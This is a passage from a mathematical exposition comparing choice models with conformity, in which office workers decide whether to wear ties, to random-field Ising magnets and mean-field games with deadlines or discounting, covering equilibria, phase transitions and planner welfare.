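- At 0.439, the tricritical point, $G$ rises as $m^6$.
- For $\varepsilon/J$ between 0.439 and 0.5, the transition is abrupt. $G$ has three equally low points, one at $m = 0$ and two at some distance from it.

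Physicists knew this diagram long before the large-deviations proof. The comment *Tricritical Point in Random-Field Ising Model* (1985) credits Amnon Aharony with the mean-field result and gives the ranges as 0 to 0.44 for the continuous transition and 0.44 to 0.5 for the abrupt one. Amaro de Matos and Perez (1991) credit the phase diagram to a 1985 paper by Salinas and Wreszinski. These treatments agree, which leaves little doubt about the diagram for a population in which everyone responds to everyone. The diagram is a less reliable guide to spins on a lattice. In *Tricritical points in systems with random fields*, Aharony found that the tricritical point departs from mean-field theory already in five dimensions, whereas the tricritical points studied earlier did so only in three.

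The table sets the magnet's transition beside the two values of $\beta J$ at which the number of equilibria changes.

| $\beta\varepsilon$ | Majorities become equilibria | The magnet changes phase | Even split becomes unstable | Share in the majority when the magnet changes phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | grows from 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.11 | 2.38 | 89% |
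| 2 | 3.36 | 4.02 | 14.2 | 99% |

When $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta J = 2.05$, an office with 83% of its people in ties is in a stable equilibrium. $G$ is 0.015 higher there than at the even split, so a magnet of 1,000 spins, half with each local field, is about four million times as likely to be near $m = 0$ as near that majority. As $\beta J$ rises, the values of $G$ at the majority and the even split become equal at $\beta J = 2.11$, where the magnet jumps from an even split to a majority of 89%. At $\beta J = 2.2$, $G$ is 0.031 lower at the majority than at the even split, but an evenly split office stays evenly split until $\beta J$ reaches 2.38. The office's state therefore depends on its history over a range of $\beta J$, while the magnet in thermal equilibrium switches at the same value whether conformity is rising or falling.

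The range becomes very wide when types are strong. At $\beta\varepsilon = 2$, the magnet switches when conformity reaches about 4, but an office that starts evenly split stays that way until conformity is more than three times as strong.

Equilibria and phases differ more as noise falls. In the office with $\varepsilon/J = 0.3$, the even split lost its stability at $\beta J = 1.12$ and regained it at 4.7. The magnet has only one transition, at 1.12, and has two opposite majorities at every lower level of noise. At $\beta J = 5$ the even split is a stable equilibrium again, but $G$ is 0.95 higher there than at the majorities. For 100 spins, this makes the even split less likely than either majority by a factor of about $10^{41}$. The magnet's phase diagram therefore doesn't show that an office could get stuck at the even split.

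Without noise, the comparison reduces to the energy per spin. This is $-\varepsilon$ if the spins follow their local fields and $-J/2$ if they are unanimous, because half of them then point against their fields and the field terms cancel. Unanimity has the lower energy only if $\varepsilon < J/2$. But it remains an equilibrium up to $\varepsilon = J$, because the majority's pull on each employee is $J$. Between $J/2$ and $J$, unanimity is therefore an equilibrium of the choice model but not a phase of the magnet.

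The difference between the two thresholds depends on the distribution of types. When types are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, Löwe and colleagues find no abrupt transition, and they find a majority phase for every $\varepsilon$ below $J$ if the noise is low enough. This is because the distribution of total tastes then has a single peak at indifference. Without a common bias, such a population has either one equilibrium or three, and the even split is unstable when there are three. Its stable equilibria are the same as its phases. This also holds for normally distributed types. The 1985 comment notes that Aharony had already found different phase diagrams for normal and two-valued fields.

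### What a planner would choose

The free energy matters outside physics if it measures something people care about. To examine whether it does, Brock and Durlauf replaced the separate employees with a planner who picks everyone's choice at once.

Their planner wants the largest total benefit but also faces random shocks, one for each of the $2^N$ configurations. If these shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the planner's problem is a logit choice with $2^N$ options instead of two, and

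$$P(x) \;\propto\; e^{\beta \times \text{total benefit of } x}.$$

This is the Gibbs rule with benefit in place of minus the energy. What remains is to add up the benefits, and here it matters whether conformity is a penalty for standing out or a bonus for fitting in. Leaving out types and the common bias, which are the same in both cases, we have

$$\sum_i -\frac{J}{2}(x_i - m)^2 = \frac{NJm^2}{2} - \frac{NJ}{2}, \qquad \sum_i Jx_i m = NJm^2 .$$

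The energy of the Curie-Weiss magnet is $-NJm^2/2$, up to a constant. With the penalty, the planner's distribution is exactly the Curie-Weiss distribution, and with the bonus it is the same distribution with $J$ doubled.

The doubling comes from the effect of each choice on other people. When one employee puts on a tie, $m$ rises by $2/N$. Under the bonus, each colleague in a tie gains $2J/N$ and each colleague without one loses the same amount, which adds up to $2Jm$ for the whole office. The employee also gains $2Jm$ from conformity by switching, so the total gain is twice the private one. Under the penalty, each colleague's benefit changes by $2J(x_j - m)/N$. These changes sum to zero because deviations from the average cancel, so the total gain equals the employee's private gain.

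With the bonus, the planner's average choice solves $m = \tanh(\beta(h + 2Jm))$, so a planner would create a majority once $\beta J$ exceeds one half. At $\beta J = 0.9$ and no common bias, the only equilibrium of an office without a planner is an even split, whereas a planner would put about 97% of people on the same side.

It may seem odd to attach a shock to a configuration when the shocks in the choice model belong to individuals. In a large population this makes no difference to the average. Suppose the planner could see every employee's shocks and assigned the ties accordingly. If a share $p$ must wear one, the best assignment yields an average shock of

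$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

plus a constant. The expression in brackets is the entropy, which also gives the logarithm, per person, of the number of configurations with a share $p$ in ties. Both planners therefore maximise the same function of $p$. The match relies on the Gumbel distribution, as the logit formula itself does.

Brock and Durlauf also ranked the equilibria by expected benefit, and their ranking agrees with the one derived earlier from the formula for $W$ under the bonus.

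With the penalty, the average benefit in an equilibrium is $-G(m)/\beta$ plus a constant, even with private types, so the magnet's phase is the equilibrium with the highest average benefit. Brock and Durlauf considered a planner facing people without lasting types, and cited the work of Amaro de Matos and Perez as a sign that the result could extend to people who differ. When $\beta\varepsilon = 1$, an office with a large majority for ties has a lower average benefit than an evenly split one if $\beta J$ is between 2.04 and 2.11, and a higher one if $\beta J$ is between 2.11 and 2.38. In both ranges the office can remain in the worse equilibrium.

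With the bonus, any lopsided equilibrium gives higher average utility than the even split, with or without private types. The magnet's phase diagram is therefore a guide to welfare only if people dislike standing out rather than enjoy fitting in, and we can't tell which is true from their choices alone.

The case without noise shows the trade-off most simply. Let half the office like ties and half dislike them, and let conformity be a penalty. If everyone follows their own type, then $m = 0$. Each person gains $\varepsilon$ from their type and loses $J/2$ for being at distance 1 from the average, which leaves

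$$\varepsilon - \frac{J}{2}$$

per person. If everyone wears a tie, nobody pays a penalty, half the office gains $\varepsilon$, and the other half loses $\varepsilon$, so the average is 0. Agreement is better on average exactly when $\varepsilon < J/2$, the same condition as for the magnet's majority.

With $J = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.7$, following types gives everyone 0.2, so employees in an office where everyone wears a tie would be better off on average if they all followed their types. They keep their ties on because an employee who took the tie off alone would gain 1.4 in comfort but incur a penalty of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, following types gives everyone $-0.2$, and employees would be better off on average if they all wore ties. An evenly split office still stays split, since following one's type is always an equilibrium. If everyone wore a tie, those who like ties would get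 0.3, but those who dislike them would fall from $-0.2$ to $-0.3$.

Under the bonus, everyone gets $\varepsilon$ when people follow their types, and the average payoff is $J$ when they all agree. Agreement therefore gives a higher average payoff whenever it is an equilibrium.

### Why a few spins look like a few people

In the game, people respond to a shared forecast and their choices are independent once that forecast is fixed, whereas spins respond to one another's actual states, so their directions are correlated. This difference almost disappears for a small group of spins in a large magnet.

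Kabluchko and Löwe prove this for the random-field model. Take any fixed number of spins, and let the rest of the magnet grow. If $G$ has a single lowest point $m$, the chosen spins become independent, and each points up with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta(Jm + \varepsilon_i)}} ,$$

which is the logit formula for a person of type $\varepsilon_i$ who expects the average $m$. Mathematicians call this property propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The name goes back to Mark Kac, who introduced it to justify an assumption of Boltzmann's about gases.

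The result holds because the spins share the random number $y$. For a given $y$, the spins are exactly independent, and each responds to $Jy$ and its own field just as people respond to a forecast. Spins are correlated only because $y$ is random. As the magnet grows, this randomness vanishes and $y$ settles at the lowest point of $G$.

If $G$ has several lowest points, $y$ can settle at more than one value. Without types or a common bias, and with $\beta J > 1$, the magnetization is near $+m$ or $-m$ with probability one half each, and every spin depends on that same unknown sign. At $\beta J = 1.5$ each spin points up half the time, yet two spins agree 87% of the time. Given the sign, they are nearly independent again. An observer who didn't know which of two dress norms an office had settled on would see the same kind of correlation between its workers' clothes.

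Random types change this. In a population of 10,000 whose members each have an even chance of liking ties, one type typically outnumbers the other by about 100. Kabluchko and Löwe show that such chance differences select one of the phases, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. For example, when $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta J = 2.2$, if 51 people in an office of 100 like ties, the odds of a majority for ties in the corresponding magnet are about 40 to 1. With 5,050 against 4,950, the odds are about $10^{80}$ to 1. But in the game, both majorities remain stable equilibria despite such an imbalance.

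The selected phase can change as the magnet grows. Each new spin brings its own field, so the surplus of one type over the other follows a random walk, and the magnet's majority changes direction whenever the surplus changes sign. Amaro de Matos and colleagues therefore treat the state of an infinitely large magnet as itself random, a random mixture of states in which the spins are independent. At the abrupt transition, the even split and the two majorities have equal free energy, but the surplus favours one of the majorities, so the even split is almost never selected.

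Chance differences in the types also affect the average more strongly at a transition. Their surplus in one direction acts like a common bias of order $N^{-1/2}$. At a continuous transition the average is proportional to the cube root of a small bias, so it typically deviates from zero by order $N^{-1/6}$. Löwe and Meiners give this scaling, along with $N^{-1/10}$ at the tricritical point. For 10,000 people these deviations are about 0.2 and 0.4, apart from constant factors. The game's equilibrium shifts in the same way, because the surplus changes the response curve.

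Gantert and colleagues determine how large a group can be before correlations show in the model without types. Away from $\beta J = 1$, the independent description, or the mixture of two when $\beta J > 1$, holds for any group that is a vanishing fraction of the population. At $\beta J = 1$ it holds only for groups much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$. In a magnet of a million spins at the threshold, the overall average typically deviates from zero by about 0.03. This deviation is hard to detect in a sample of 100 spins, where the sampling error is 0.1, but clear in a sample of 10,000, where the error is 0.01. The deviation and the sampling error are equal at about 1,000 spins. For the random-field model with a single phase, Kabluchko and Löwe prove independence for groups growing almost as fast as $\sqrt{N}$, provided the minimum of $G$ isn't flat.

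The whole population is always large enough to show the difference. In the game the average has variance $(1 - m^2)/N$. For the magnet without types, Löwe and Meiners give

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1 - m^2}{1 - \beta J(1 - m^2)},$$

and the term subtracted in the denominator is the slope of the response curve at $m$. Each chance deviation draws in other spins, which draw in more, as in the successive rounds of influence that amplified a small bias. At $\beta J = 0.9$, the number of ties among 10,000 people varies by about 50 around 5,000 in the game and by about 160 in the magnet. In an office of 100 at $\beta J = 1.5$, the majority of 93 varies by 2.6 in the game and by 3.3 in the magnet.

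## What happens when people plan their changes of opinion up to a deadline?

Dai Pra and colleagues let people plan ahead, whereas in the earlier models people chose once or reconsidered without looking ahead. Each person can change sides at any moment before a deadline, incurs a larger penalty for changing quickly, and earns a reward that depends only on the side held at the end. The equilibria still solve an equation of the form $m = R(m)$, and a later deadline has much the same effect as less noise. There is one equilibrium when the deadline is early, but there can be three or five when it is late. Unlike the magnet's phases, these equilibria depend on where the population starts.

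### The cost of changing sides

Suppose a photographer will take a picture of the whole office at time $T$, and employees care about ties only in that picture. At the start, the average choice is $m_0$ both among those who like ties and among those who dislike them. An employee of type $\varepsilon_i$ (either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$) whose choice in the picture is $x$ gains $x(m + \varepsilon_i)$, where $m$ is the average choice at time $T$. This is the earlier payoff that rewards conformity, with $J = 1$.

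Until then, each employee controls a switching rate $u$. Someone with rate $u$ changes over within a short time $dt$ with probability $u\,dt$, and keeping up that rate costs $u^2/2$ per unit of time. An employee who expects the final average to be $m$ therefore minimises

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^T u(t)^2\,dt \;-\; x(T)\,(m + \varepsilon_i)\right].$$

Nobody can be certain of switching at a chosen moment, because that would require an infinite switching rate. This uncertainty about timing is the only source of randomness in the game, which has no momentary shocks.

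### The best plan for one employee

As before, call $a = m + \varepsilon_i$ the employee's pull towards a tie, and suppose it is positive. Someone who already wears a tie has no reason to switch. For someone without one, let $z(t)$ be the value of switching at time $t$, defined as the expected remaining cost without a tie minus the expected remaining cost with one. Over a short time $dt$, switching at rate $u$ adds a cost of $\tfrac12u^2\,dt$ and reduces the expected remaining cost by $z$ with probability $u\,dt$. The net cost per unit time, $\tfrac12u^2 - uz$, is lowest at $u = z$, so the best rate equals the value of switching.

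The value itself changes as the deadline approaches. With the best rate, a person without a tie gains $z^2/2$ per unit of time from being able to switch, and this opportunity shrinks as time runs out. Hence

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{z^2}{2}, \qquad z(T) = 2a .$$

The final value is $2a$ because the reward is $a$ with a tie and $-a$ without one. Dividing by $z^2$ shows that $1/z$ falls at the constant rate $\tfrac12$, which gives

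$$z(t) = \frac{2a}{1 + a(T - t)} .$$

If the pull is negative, the same formulas hold with the two options exchanged and $|a|$ in place of $a$.

People therefore hurry more as the photograph approaches. Take $T = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and suppose everyone expects $m = 0.4$. An employee who likes ties has a pull of 0.7. If they aren't yet wearing one, their switching rate rises from 0.58 at the start to 1.4 at the end, because being without a tie matters less while there is still time to change. Someone who dislikes ties has a pull of only 0.1, and their rate rises only from 0.17 to 0.20.

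Adding up the rate over the whole period gives $2\ln(1 + aT)$, so the chance that someone on the less preferred side is still there at the deadline is

$$\frac{1}{(1 + |a|T)^2} .$$

In the example it is 17% for those who like ties and 69% for those who dislike them. The population's total cost of effort stays constant throughout, because fewer and fewer people still have to change but each tries harder.

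### From plans to an equilibrium

At the start, a share $(1 - m_0)/2$ of each type is without a tie. If the type's pull is positive, only the people who fail to switch in time remain without one, and the type's average at the deadline is

$$1 - \frac{1 - m_0}{(1 + aT)^2} .$$

If the pull is negative, the average is $-1 + (1 + m_0)/(1 + |a|T)^2$. With $s_\pm$ for the signs of the two pulls $m + \varepsilon$ and $m - \varepsilon$, the mean over both types is

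$$R(m) = \frac{s_+}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1 - s_+m_0}{(1 + |m + \varepsilon|T)^2}\right] + \frac{s_-}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1 - s_-m_0}{(1 + |m - \varepsilon|T)^2}\right],$$

and an equilibrium is a value with $m = R(m)$. Dai Pra and colleagues call this the consistency equation.

In the example, if an office starts evenly split and its employees expect $m = 0.4$, it ends up at 0.57, so 0.4 is not an equilibrium. If the employees revise their forecast to 0.57, recalculate, and keep repeating this, they arrive at 0.84, which means 92% wear ties. Here, an equilibrium is stable if such revisions return to it after a small disturbance. People make these revisions in their heads before the clock starts, whereas in the one-shot model the revisions could also describe successive days in the office.

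The solution is simple because the reward depends on the average at a single moment. Each employee needs to forecast only one number instead of the whole path of opinion, and once that number is fixed, the two types can plan separately.

### Why the deadline acts like an inverse temperature

Measure time in units of the deadline, $s = t/T$, and let $v = Tu$ be the switching rate in these units. Multiplying the cost by $T$, which does not change the best plan, turns it into

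$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^1 v(s)^2\,ds \;-\; T\,x\,(m + \varepsilon_i)\right],$$

where $x$ is again the choice at the deadline. All deadlines now have length 1, and $T$ multiplies the reward, just as $\beta$ multiplies the payoff relative to the shocks in the logit model. The consistency equation accordingly contains $T$ only in the products $Tm$ and $T\varepsilon$.

If the conformity strength were $J$ and the cost of switching were $cu^2/2$, the equation would contain $TJ/c$ instead of $T$ and $\varepsilon/J$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Doubling the time people have therefore has the same effect as halving the cost of switching.

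The analogy is closest when pulls are weak and opinions start evenly split. A type with a small pull $a$ then ends with an average of about $2Ta$, compared with $\beta a$ in the logit model, so $2T$ corresponds to $\beta$. When pulls are strong, the share of people who end up against their own interest falls exponentially with $\beta$ in the logit model, but only as $1/T^2$ with the deadline $T$.

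### Without types, from an even start

Let everyone be alike, with $\varepsilon = 0$, and start from an even split. If people come to expect one more tie, the response is $2T$ more ties, so the even split is stable up to $T = 1/2$ and unstable beyond. For a positive $m$, the consistency equation is

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + mT)^2} .$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $m$ leaves the quadratic equation $T^2m^2 + T(2 - T)m + 1 - 2T = 0$, whose positive solution is

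$$m = \frac{T - 2 + \sqrt{T^2 + 4T}}{2T} .$$

The positive equilibrium exists only for $T > 1/2$, and by symmetry its negative is an equilibrium too. At $T = 1$ the three equilibria are 0 and about $\pm 0.618$, so 81% of the office agree in either of the nonzero ones. At $T = 2$ the majority is 93%.

Just above the threshold, $m$ is approximately $\tfrac83(T - \tfrac12)$, so the majority grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. In the Curie-Weiss model it grows as the square root of that distance and is much larger at first. When $T$ is 10% above its threshold, $m$ is 0.12, compared with 0.50 in the Curie-Weiss model when $\beta J$ is 10% above 1.

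The reason is the shape of the response curve near $m = 0$. The logit curve is almost straight there, and its first correction is of order $m^3$. Here the correction is of order $m^2$, because people who are already on the side they prefer never move. When the expected majority leans towards wearing ties, only people without one can respond, and some of them would have switched anyway. The slope of the curve therefore starts to fall immediately on both sides of $m = 0$.

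We can express this in the terms of the one-shot model. From an even start, the game has exactly the same response curve as a one-shot choice in which the momentary part of people's taste, $\theta$, has the density

$$g(\theta) = \frac{T}{(1 + T|\theta|)^3} .$$

The density has a pointed peak of height $T$ at indifference. The earlier condition for several equilibria, $J > 1/(2\max f)$, then gives $T > 1/2$ for $J = 1$. With planning, people still face the one-shot problem, but with this pointed distribution of shocks instead of the bell-shaped one.

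### Without types, from a lopsided start

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, worked out the game without types for every starting average. Three equilibria exist once $T$ exceeds the solution, between 1/2 and 2, of

$$|m_0| = \frac{(2T - 1)^2(T + 4)}{27\,T} .$$

If 62.5% of people wear ties at the start ($m_0 = 0.25$), the threshold is 1.10. At $T = 2$ the equilibria are 0.91, −0.08 and −0.82. The first enlarges the initial majority and the last reverses it. The reversal is possible because, if everyone expects the photograph to show an office without ties, those who now wear one have a reason to take it off, which makes the expectation correct.

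The majority can reverse even if everyone wears a tie at the start. The threshold is then $T = 2$, and at $T = 3$ one equilibrium has 92% of the office without ties. A larger initial majority needs a longer deadline to reverse because more people have to switch.

### Types, from an even start

Now let half the office like ties and half dislike them, and begin with an even split within each type. The even split remains an equilibrium, and the slope of the response curve there is

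$$R'(0) = \frac{2T}{(1 + \varepsilon T)^3} .$$

This slope rises with $T$ to a maximum of $8/(27\varepsilon)$ at $T = 1/(2\varepsilon)$, then falls. If $\varepsilon$ is above 8/27 (about 0.296), the slope never exceeds 1 and the even split is stable whatever the deadline. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the even split is unstable over a range of deadlines and stable again for longer ones.

A long deadline restores stability because nearly everyone has time to reach the side they prefer. If people come to expect a slight majority for ties, those who like ties try a little harder to reach their side, and those who dislike them try a little less hard. This changes how many of them get there in time if the deadline is short, but almost all of them do anyway if it is long.

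Majorities, too, become possible as the deadline lengthens. Calculated from the consistency equation, the changes are as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Majorities appear at $T$ | Share in the majority then | Even split unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | grows from 50% | for $T$ above 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 61% | for $T$ between 0.77 and 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 75% | never |
| 0.7 | 5.70 | 92% | never |

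With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the number of equilibria goes from one to five, then to three, and back to five. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it goes from one to five and stays there. Majorities are possible for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 if the deadline is long enough, and this limit on $\varepsilon$ is the same as in the one-shot model without noise.

In every row with types, the new majority appears at some distance from the even split, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the logit model, the density of total tastes keeps a single peak when types are weak, but two pointed peaks never merge, so any $\varepsilon$ above zero leaves a dip between them. The people a slight majority could sway would have tastes in that dip. The response curve therefore steepens as $m$ moves away from 0 and starts to flatten only beyond $m = \varepsilon$, so a majority has to exceed $\varepsilon$ when it first appears.

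### Four kinds of equilibrium

When the initial opinions are unevenly split, Dai Pra and colleagues classify the equilibria in two ways. An equilibrium is polarised if $|m|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, which makes the majority large enough that employees of both types want to be on its side. It is coherent if the final majority is on the same side as the initial one.

The first label differs from everyday usage. An office with one camp in ties and one without, which would normally be called polarised, is *unpolarised* here because each type is heading for its own preferred side. An office where nearly everyone wears a tie is polarised.

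Dai Pra and colleagues map the equilibria in the $(\varepsilon, T)$ plane for a starting average of 0.25 and find nine regions. The table follows their numbering. Its values of $m$ solve the consistency equation at one sample point in each region.

| Region | $\varepsilon$ | $T$ | Number of equilibria | Polarised, coherent | Unpolarised, coherent | Unpolarised, incoherent | Polarised, incoherent |
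|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 1 | – | 0.39 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| 7 | 0.51 | 2 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.13, 0.44 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 0.70, 0.83 | 0.04 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.85 | – | – | −0.17, −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 0.98 | – | −0.06 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.04, 0.16 | −0.23 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.04, 0.48 | – | −0.57, −0.89 |
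| 4 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 | 0.66, 0.95 | 0.01 | – | −0.75, −0.89 |

In each row, counting up from the smallest equilibrium, the first, third and fifth are stable and the others are tipping points. In region 3, for example, the office can settle with 6%, 52% or 97% of people wearing ties.

In regions 7 and 8, all three equilibria keep the initial majority, but they differ in whether it grows large or shrinks until most people dress to their own taste. In regions 1 and 5, only one of the three keeps it, and whether nearly everyone ends up with or without a tie depends on people's expectations.

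Dai Pra and colleagues prove that the response curve crosses the diagonal from below at the unpolarised incoherent equilibrium, so this equilibrium is always a tipping point. An office that starts with most people in ties can therefore end up with most people not wearing them only if that majority overrides types. It cannot settle into a stable state in which people dress to taste and slightly fewer than half wear ties.

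### Where the boundaries lie

One boundary has a simple derivation. At $m = \varepsilon$, employees who dislike ties are exactly indifferent, so they make no effort and keep their starting average $m_0$. Those who like ties have a pull of $2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ to be the final average, we need

$$\varepsilon = \frac12\left[m_0 + 1 - \frac{1 - m_0}{(1 + 2\varepsilon T)^2}\right], \qquad\text{or}\qquad T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1 - m_0}{1 + m_0 - 2\varepsilon}} - 1\right).$$

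At this deadline an equilibrium changes from unpolarised to polarised. The formula has a positive solution only if $\varepsilon$ lies between $m_0$ and $(1 + m_0)/2$, or between 0.25 and 0.625 for this starting point.

If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, the initial majority already outweighs people's types, and a polarised coherent equilibrium exists for every deadline. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.625, the majority cannot pass $\varepsilon$ gradually, because the average would be only 0.625 even if every employee who likes ties put one on and those who dislike them did nothing. Equilibria with large majorities can still exist, but they appear as a pair at a distance from the existing equilibrium, as in region 8.

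The equilibrium is always unique when the deadline $T$ is short. The slope of the response curve is never more than $2T(1 + |m_0|)$, so the curve can cross the diagonal only once if $T$ is below $1/(2 + 2|m_0|)$. For $m_0 = 0.25$ this guarantees a unique equilibrium up to $T = 0.4$, and solving the equation shows that it is unique for every $\varepsilon$ up to about $T = 0.71$. With so little time, the people who would have to change their opinions to create a second equilibrium would need to put in more effort than they are willing to make.

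### Why more time can mean fewer equilibria

Dai Pra and colleagues point out that near $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the number of equilibria can fall as the deadline $T$ gets later. At $\varepsilon = 0.51$ there is one equilibrium up to $T = 0.790$, three up to 0.815, one again up to 1.18, three up to 2.79, and five after that.

This happens because, in an office where people dress to taste, the majority first grows and then shrinks as the deadline lengthens. At the start, 37.5% of those who like ties are not wearing one, and their pull to put one on is $0.51 + 0.25 = 0.76$. Of those who dislike ties, 62.5% are wearing one, and their pull to take it off is only $0.51 - 0.25 = 0.26$. With a short deadline, the number of people who switch is proportional to the size of the group times its pull, which is 0.285 for the first group and 0.163 for the second. The majority for ties therefore grows, because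 more people put ties on than take them off.

When the deadline is far off, both groups have time to finish changing their opinions. Nearly everyone ends up following their own taste, and since there are equal numbers of each type, the majority's margin shrinks towards zero.

At $\varepsilon = 0.51$, the majority grows large enough in between to outweigh a dislike of ties. Employees who dislike ties then stop taking them off, so the equilibrium in which people dress to taste no longer exists. This equilibrium returns at $T = 1.18$, when the slower group has enough time to catch up. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the majority never grows that large, so this equilibrium exists for every deadline.

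The short interval with three equilibria, from $T = 0.790$ to $0.815$, has a further cause. When the expected average is just below $\varepsilon$, the 62.5% of tie-haters who wear a tie want to take it off. When it is just above, the 37.5% without a tie want to put one on. More people can respond on the lower side, so the response curve has a kink at $m = \varepsilon$ and is steeper below it. When the kink reaches the diagonal, two new equilibria appear, one on each side of the kink, slightly before the old one disappears. At $T = 0.8$ the three equilibria are at 0.43, 0.49 and 0.51, too close together to tell apart by counting ties in an office.

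The kink comes from the assumption that people never change sides without effort. If choices also fluctuated on their own, as they do in the game with no end date in *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (2026), the kink would presumably be rounded off and this interval might vanish. The longer gap, in which the office has no equilibrium with people dressing to taste, depends on the two groups' different speeds and should be less sensitive to this assumption.

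The number of equilibria does not change steadily with stubbornness either. At $T = 3$ and the same starting average, there are three equilibria for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.40, five up to 0.53, three up to 0.66, and one beyond. Stubbornness lets people keep to their own taste, which adds a stable equilibrium and a tipping point, but it also makes large majorities harder to sustain, which removes equilibria of both kinds. The majority against ties disappears first because more people would have to change their opinion to produce it. In the one-shot model, where neither side has a head start, both majorities disappear at the same value of $\varepsilon$, and the number of equilibria drops directly from five to one.

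### What the game shares with the random-field magnet

Increasing $T$ in the game has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$ in the magnet, because both strengthen the reward relative to the obstacles. When the parameter is small, only one average is possible. When it is large and types are weak enough, there are several. Dai Pra and colleagues stress that this multiplicity also arises in a similar way. With any finite number of players, their game has exactly one equilibrium, just as a finite magnet has exactly one Gibbs distribution, and several possibilities appear only in the limit of an infinite population.

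A small $T$ resembles a high temperature in allowing only one outcome. The clearest difference is the effect of the starting point. At a very high temperature the magnet is evenly split whatever its earlier state, while with a very short deadline the office stays nearly as it was, with $m$ close to $m_0$.

A lopsided start acts like a skewed distribution of tastes, because an employee's present clothes work like a momentary taste for keeping them on. The game has the response curve of a one-shot choice whose momentary tastes have the density $g(\theta)$ from before, multiplied by $1 + m_0$ on the side of ties and by $1 - m_0$ on the other. With a skewed distribution, new equilibria normally appear at a distance from the existing one. A common bias would shift everyone's pull by the same amount and would matter however long the deadline was, whereas the influence of the start fades as $T$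 grows. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any start short of unanimity, the equilibria then approach $-1$, $-\varepsilon$, 0, $\varepsilon$ and 1, the five values of the one-shot model without noise.

Two features of the magnet's phase diagram do not carry over to the game. The game has no tricritical point separating weak types from moderate ones, because a majority from an even start appears abruptly for every positive $\varepsilon$, as the pointed peaks imply. The game also has majority equilibria up to $\varepsilon = J$, whereas the magnet has a majority only up to $\varepsilon = J/2$. Planning does not cause this second difference, because the one-shot model without noise has it too.

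The game does have a counterpart to the free energy. For the version without types, Cecchin and colleagues consider a planner who steers the whole population and minimises its average effort minus half the square of the final average. The magnet's energy contains the same factor of one half. The equilibria of the game satisfy the conditions that the planner's best solution must satisfy, and at an equilibrium $m$ the planner's cost is

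$$\varphi(m) = T m^2\,(1 - |m|) - \frac{m^2}{2} .$$

When opinion starts evenly split and $T = 1$, the cost is 0 at the even split and $-0.045$ at each of the two majorities, so the majorities tie for the lowest cost, as the two phases of the Curie-Weiss magnet do. An uneven start breaks the tie. For $m_0 = 0.25$ and $T = 2$, the cost is $-0.25$ at the equilibrium that keeps the initial majority, $-0.10$ at the one that reverses it, and slightly above zero at the tipping point. In the magnet, breaking the tie requires a uniform field.

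The same construction extends to types if the planner also counts how well people's final choices match their own tastes. When the deadline is very long, the effort term becomes negligible because people can spread their effort over so much time. The rest of the total that the planner minimizes is $-\tfrac12$ for a unanimous office and $-\varepsilon$ for one in which everyone dresses to taste. These are also the magnet's energies per spin without noise, so the planner's best outcome is the magnet's phase.

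## Is there still a transition when the game has no end date?

Two recent games in which people plan ahead indefinitely still have a transition. When conformity is weak, the only equilibrium with a constant average is the even split. Once conformity passes a threshold, two opposite majorities appear. How fast these majorities grow as conformity increases further depends on the penalty people incur for controlling their choices.

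### Discounting and stationary equilibria

In the game with a photograph, only the choice at the deadline counted. Now suppose employees gain continuously from matching the office, at a rate of $\tfrac{J}{2}xm$ per unit of time. When the office is unanimous, matching it rather than doing the opposite is worth $J$ per unit of time. Over an endless future these gains would add up to infinity, so the models discount them. A gain at time $t$ counts $e^{-rt}$ times as much as the same gain now, where $r$ is the discount rate. At $r = 1$, a gain one unit of time away counts for 37% of its full value.

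A stationary equilibrium is an average $m$ that stays constant when everyone expects it to last and plans accordingly. Individuals still change their minds, but as many employees put ties on as take them off. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a natural concept for games without a fixed endpoint. If the future looks the same tomorrow as it does today, the best plan does not depend on the date. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) adds that these equilibria are easier to compute, and that one can often show that a population approaches them. However, one of the games below has equilibria in which $m$ never settles to a constant value.

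### A quadratic cost of switching

*Synchronization Games* (Höfer and Soner, 2024; published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2026) studies such a game with two options and no private types. Employees switch between the options by accident at a rate $k$, for instance because their only clean shirt does not go with a tie. They can raise this rate by $u$ at a cost of $u^2/2$ per unit of time, but they cannot lower it below $k$.

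Let $w$ be the value of wearing a tie, that is, how much better off a person with a tie is than one without, counting the whole discounted future. Suppose the majority wears ties, so that $w$ is positive. As in the game with a deadline, the best extra switching rate for someone without a tie is $w$, and someone with a tie makes no effort. In a stationary equilibrium

$$rw = Jm - 2kw - \frac{w^2}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{w}{2k + w}.$$

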